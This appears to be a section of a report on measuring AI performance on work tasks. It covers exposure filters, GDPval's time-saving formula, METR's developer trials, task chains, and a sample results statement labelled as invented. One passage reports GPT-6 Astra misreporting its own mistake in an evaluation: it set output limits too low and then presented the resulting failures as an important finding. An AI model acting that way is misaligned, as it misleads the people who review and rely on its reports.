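Many suite builders use estimated exposure to decide which tasks to test, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* did with its 10% filter. This saves money but raises the pass rate. Suppose a domain has 100 tasks, 60 of them rated as exposed, and a model can do 45 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. The model would pass 75% of the tasks in a suite limited to exposed tasks, compared with 53% of all tasks in the domain.

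| Tasks tested | Tasks the model can do | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 53 | 53% |
| The 60 rated as exposed | 45 | 75% |
| 60 chosen by a more accurate filter | 50 | 83% |

When builders use exposure ratings to filter the tasks in an evaluation suite, a more accurate rating removes more of the tasks that the model would fail. Replacing an old rating with a better one can therefore raise the share of tasks passed even if the model has not improved.

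Because the filter removes tasks with low exposure ratings, the evaluation also misses the eight unexposed tasks that the model can do. Without low-rated tasks, the suite cannot show whether the ratings predict performance.

Builders can fix both problems by testing a random sample of the excluded tasks. If they test 20 of the 40 and the model passes four, they can estimate that it would pass about eight in all. Adding these to the 45 gives 53% for the whole domain. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but it is better than assuming the model would fail every excluded task.

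### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Good for | Poor guide to |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure from a rubric | Covering every occupation cheaply and choosing which tasks to test first | Which office tasks a model does well |
| Simulated exposure | Finding the steps and obstacles that limit time savings | Actual minutes saved, until someone checks them with workers |
| Observed usage | Tracking adoption and finding tasks that people consider worth trying | The quality of the work, and tasks done with other companies' models |
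| Measured performance | Deciding whether outputs meet a stated standard | Tasks outside the suite |

A law firm could use exposure ratings to help choose which of the 22 tasks to examine, and a simulated breakdown might show that client confidentiality rules out the most promising ones. The firm's own usage records would show which work its lawyers already give to a model. The firm would then test the model on those tasks.

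Cases where a model's test results don't match its actual use are the most useful. If a model passes 90% of a law firm's test items on leases but nobody uses it for leases, the firm should look for an obstacle, such as software that can't open its files. If lawyers use the model every day for wills but it passes only 40% of those items, the firm should first check the wills it has already sent out.

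## What task scores say about time saved and jobs

A law firm that knows a model passes 80% of drafting test items may still not know how many hours the model would save, because someone has to read every draft to find the bad ones and then rewrite them. Patwardhan and colleagues converted GDPval's win rates into time with a formula that counts both the reviewing and the rewriting.

### Trying the model once

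In this scenario, an expert gives the task to the model, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output is not good enough.

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On GDPval's 220 public items, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes for the work and 109 minutes for a review. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected time is

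4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert takes 404 minutes without the model and 360 minutes with it, so they work 1.12 times as fast with it. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the expert takes 464 minutes and works at 0.87 times their unaided speed.

| Model | Win rate | Model's own speed against a person's | Try once, then redo | Keep trying until one is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
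| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same items, which would make retrying less useful. But Patwardhan and colleagues expect experts to improve their prompts and review faster with practice.

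The expert breaks even when the work saved on good outputs equals the time spent getting and checking all of them:

win rate × human time = model time + review time

Without the model's few minutes, the break-even win rate is 109 ÷ 404, or about 27%. GPT-5's 4.5 minutes raise it to 28%.

All four models are now well behind the best models, but the formula still applies. With a model that won 70% of the time, the expert would work about 1.7 times as fast. Even with a model that always won, the expert would work only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing would still take 109 minutes.

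### What moves the break-even point

Once models can finish a task in minutes, review time matters most for how much time they save. The table varies only the review time and holds GPT-5's speed and win rate constant.

| Review time | Break-even win rate | Expert's speed with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9% | 1.44 times |
| 60 minutes | 16% | 1.30 times |
| 109 minutes | 28% | 1.12 times |
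| 200 minutes | 51% | 0.90 times |

The 109-minute figure may be too high for ordinary work, since GDPval's graders were comparing at least two deliverables for a request they had not written. A lawyer who briefed the model could probably judge one draft faster. But a lawyer who is responsible for the will may read it more carefully than a grader.

The human time is also uncertain because experts reported it themselves. The paper also lists an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 items, which would lower the break-even rate to about 20%.

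Errors that take a long time to fix raise the break-even rate. Suppose that on 2% of tasks the reviewer misses a mistake that the expert working alone would not have made, and that each mistake takes 40 hours to fix. That adds an average of 48 minutes per task and raises the break-even rate from 28% to 40%, which would turn GPT-5's small gain into a small loss. Setup time also raises the break-even rate. If a firm spends 200 hours on software, security checks and training, and uses the model for 500 tasks, setup adds 24 minutes per task.

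The success criterion has an even larger effect. The formula counts only outright wins as successes, so it assumes the expert redoes every tie and every output that is usable but worse than a professional's. By the earlier rough estimate, about 82% of GPT-5's outputs were usable. An expert who accepted all of those would work 2.2 times as fast, though clients would sometimes get worse work than the expert's own.

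Averages can also understate how much work experts have to redo, because GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer and the failed outputs are therefore disproportionately long ones. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% on 12-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. Multiplying the average loss rate of 60% by the average length of seven hours gives 4.2 hours of redoing per task, but the actual average is 5.2 hours. An expert can avoid much of this lost time by using the model only for tasks where its win rate is above that task's break-even rate.

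### Measured time

The formula estimates how long people would take, but GDPval did not time experts working with a model. METR timed software developers working with AI tools in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. Willison suspects that people need a lot of practice before these tools help them much.

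Another possible reason, based on the break-even formula, is that these developers knew their projects well enough to do the work quickly themselves, while checking a model's changes still took time. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the model's attempt takes 40 minutes to review, the model has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save any time.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero change.

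METR considers even these results unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was banned. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates.

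The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's concern, since the tasks that developers held back were probably of that kind, but it does not show how large the missing savings were.

Self-reports are much higher. In METR's (2026) spring survey of AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

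A newer design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for the same task of making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

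### Work that a score leaves out

GDPval's formula covers the time from when the expert has a complete brief to when a good deliverable exists. It excludes time spent working out what the client needs.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work required models to gather more of the context themselves. In one pilot experiment described by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the final write-up might well have believed that claim.

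The best models earned only partial marks in that evaluation, but the researchers had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. The change at Epoch AI came when the model could do a whole task to the required standard, and a partial score would not have shown which task that would be.

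Tests with a single prompt also leave out what the user contributes. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) studied people using a model for a financial valuation. Including more of the model's material generally improved their work, but it helped less when the model's answers were incoherent or far from what the user already knew. Two workers could therefore get different results from the same model, even though it has one published score.

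Responsibility also limits the time saved. A lawyer who signs a will must be able to defend it, no matter who or what drafted it. Higher pass rates reduce the time spent redoing drafts, but review time falls only if the lawyer, the firm and its insurer accept lighter checks.

### Why 80% of tasks is not 80% of a job

Suppose a lawyer's 40-hour week consists of ten tasks and a model passes eight of them. Those eight take up only 24 hours, because the other two, negotiating and appearing in court, are long. The lawyer still reviews everything the model produces, which takes 27% of the time those tasks originally took, as in GDPval, and redoes the one output in ten that fails.

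| Work | Hours without the model | Hours with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks passed | 24 | 6.5 for review + 2.4 for redoing |
| Two tasks failed | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24.9** |

A model that passes 80% of the tasks saves 38% of the lawyer's time. A firm with one lawyer cannot cut that job, because it still needs somebody to do the two tasks the model fails. A firm with several lawyers could reassign the work and employ fewer people, or take on more clients.

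Whether the saved hours lead to more finished work depends on the slowest remaining stage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

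Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. Among engineers, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a large loss of engineering jobs remains possible. The data end in March 2026, and newer agents may write code that needs less correction or take over more of the reviewing.

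#### The order of the steps

The position of the steps a model can do also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can complete several in a row, called a chain, before a person checks the final result.

Suppose a job has six one-hour steps, a model can do four of them perfectly, and each check of its work takes 20 minutes. If the model's four steps come one after another, the worker does the other two by hand and checks once, for a total of 2 hours 20 minutes. If the worker's two steps split the model's four into three groups, the worker checks three times and the total is three hours. The model can do 67% of the steps in both cases.

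When the model can make mistakes, each extra step in a chain of AI steps adds another chance of failure. Still, a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because handing that step to a person would break the chain and require another check.

This also means that better scores can have little effect for a while and then a large one. Small improvements don't change how a firm organises its work until the model is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps. Several steps can then move to AI at once.

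Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in records of AI use. Steps done by AI tend to sit next to each other, and workflows with scattered AI-suitable steps use AI for fewer of them than workflows with the same share of suitable steps grouped together. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to order the tasks in each occupation. The results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order, which makes them more credible. Neither test measured hours or costs.

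### Benchmark gains and usage

Scores are somewhat related to how businesses use models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) compared GDPval results with business customers' use of its most capable models. Departments tended to shift more of their usage to those models if GPT-5.6 had brought larger GDPval gains in their kind of work. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

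A correlation of 0.34 means benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. OpenAI cautions that benchmarks miss some of what drives usage. The study covers only OpenAI's customers, and a department can send more requests to a model without finishing its work any sooner.

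### Tying a score to a claim

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) offers a three-step method for limiting claims to what a benchmark tested.

1. Define the work activity. "Law" is too broad and "summarization" too narrow, so they derive 18 activities from 12,464 O\*NET task statements, including analysis, inspection, advising and record-keeping.
2. Specify the tested setting. This covers the materials supplied, the tools, the role and what the model may decide in it, and the stage of the workflow, such as a first draft or a final check.
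3. Score the work product, meaning whatever the next person or system would receive. For a revised contract, that includes the marked changes and the reasons for them as well as the new wording.

They apply the method to one item from each of three benchmarks. The GDPval task is to create a tool that assesses the risk of applicants for federal grants. The task from OfficeQA Pro, which tests questions about US Treasury records, is to do an inflation-adjusted calculation from defence spending in 1940 and 1953. The task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, is to write a script that uploads a file to a dated storage folder.

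| Benchmark | Main activities | What counts towards the score | Claim the score supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Inspection, design | The finished tool, compared with an expert's | The model can produce a specified compliance document | Use in a real grant review, approval, audit trail |
| OfficeQA Pro | Record-keeping, analysis | The final number | The model can calculate correctly from these records | A memo or table of evidence that a colleague could check |
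| APEX-SWE | Following a procedure, record-keeping | A working script and the uploaded file | The model can complete a specified integration task | Access review, live deployment, reversing a faulty change |

APEX-SWE checks that the software has changed, which is closer to the job than checking a number or a document. A firm that relied on the script would still need someone to approve its access to company data and watch for failures. OfficeQA Pro's answers are the easiest to grade, but if an analyst handed over only a number, colleagues couldn't check it.

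Three items cannot characterise whole benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues present them only as illustrations. Their method also does not cover how builders sample tasks or how reliable the graders are, and a statement of results needs to include both.

### A model results statement

The following statement describes an imaginary test of the legal suite. Its figures are invented.

> Model X passed nine of the 15 tasks tested from O\*NET's list of 22 tasks for US lawyers (release 29.1). The suite excludes five tasks that involve court appearances or supervising staff, and it has too few items for two others. Practising lawyers wrote ten items for each tested task, and every item supplied a full written brief and required a complete work product. The model had access to the files but not to the internet, and made one attempt at each item. An output passed if a lawyer could send it to the client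 unedited and it contained no severe error. A task passed if at least eight of its ten outputs did. Two lawyers rated each output separately, agreeing on 84% of outputs (Cohen's kappa 0.56), and a third settled disagreements. In total, 114 of the 150 outputs passed, or 76% (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). With only ten items per task, the number of tasks on which the model's true pass rate is at least 80% could plausibly be anywhere from five to ten. The test did not measure review time, hours saved or effects on employment.
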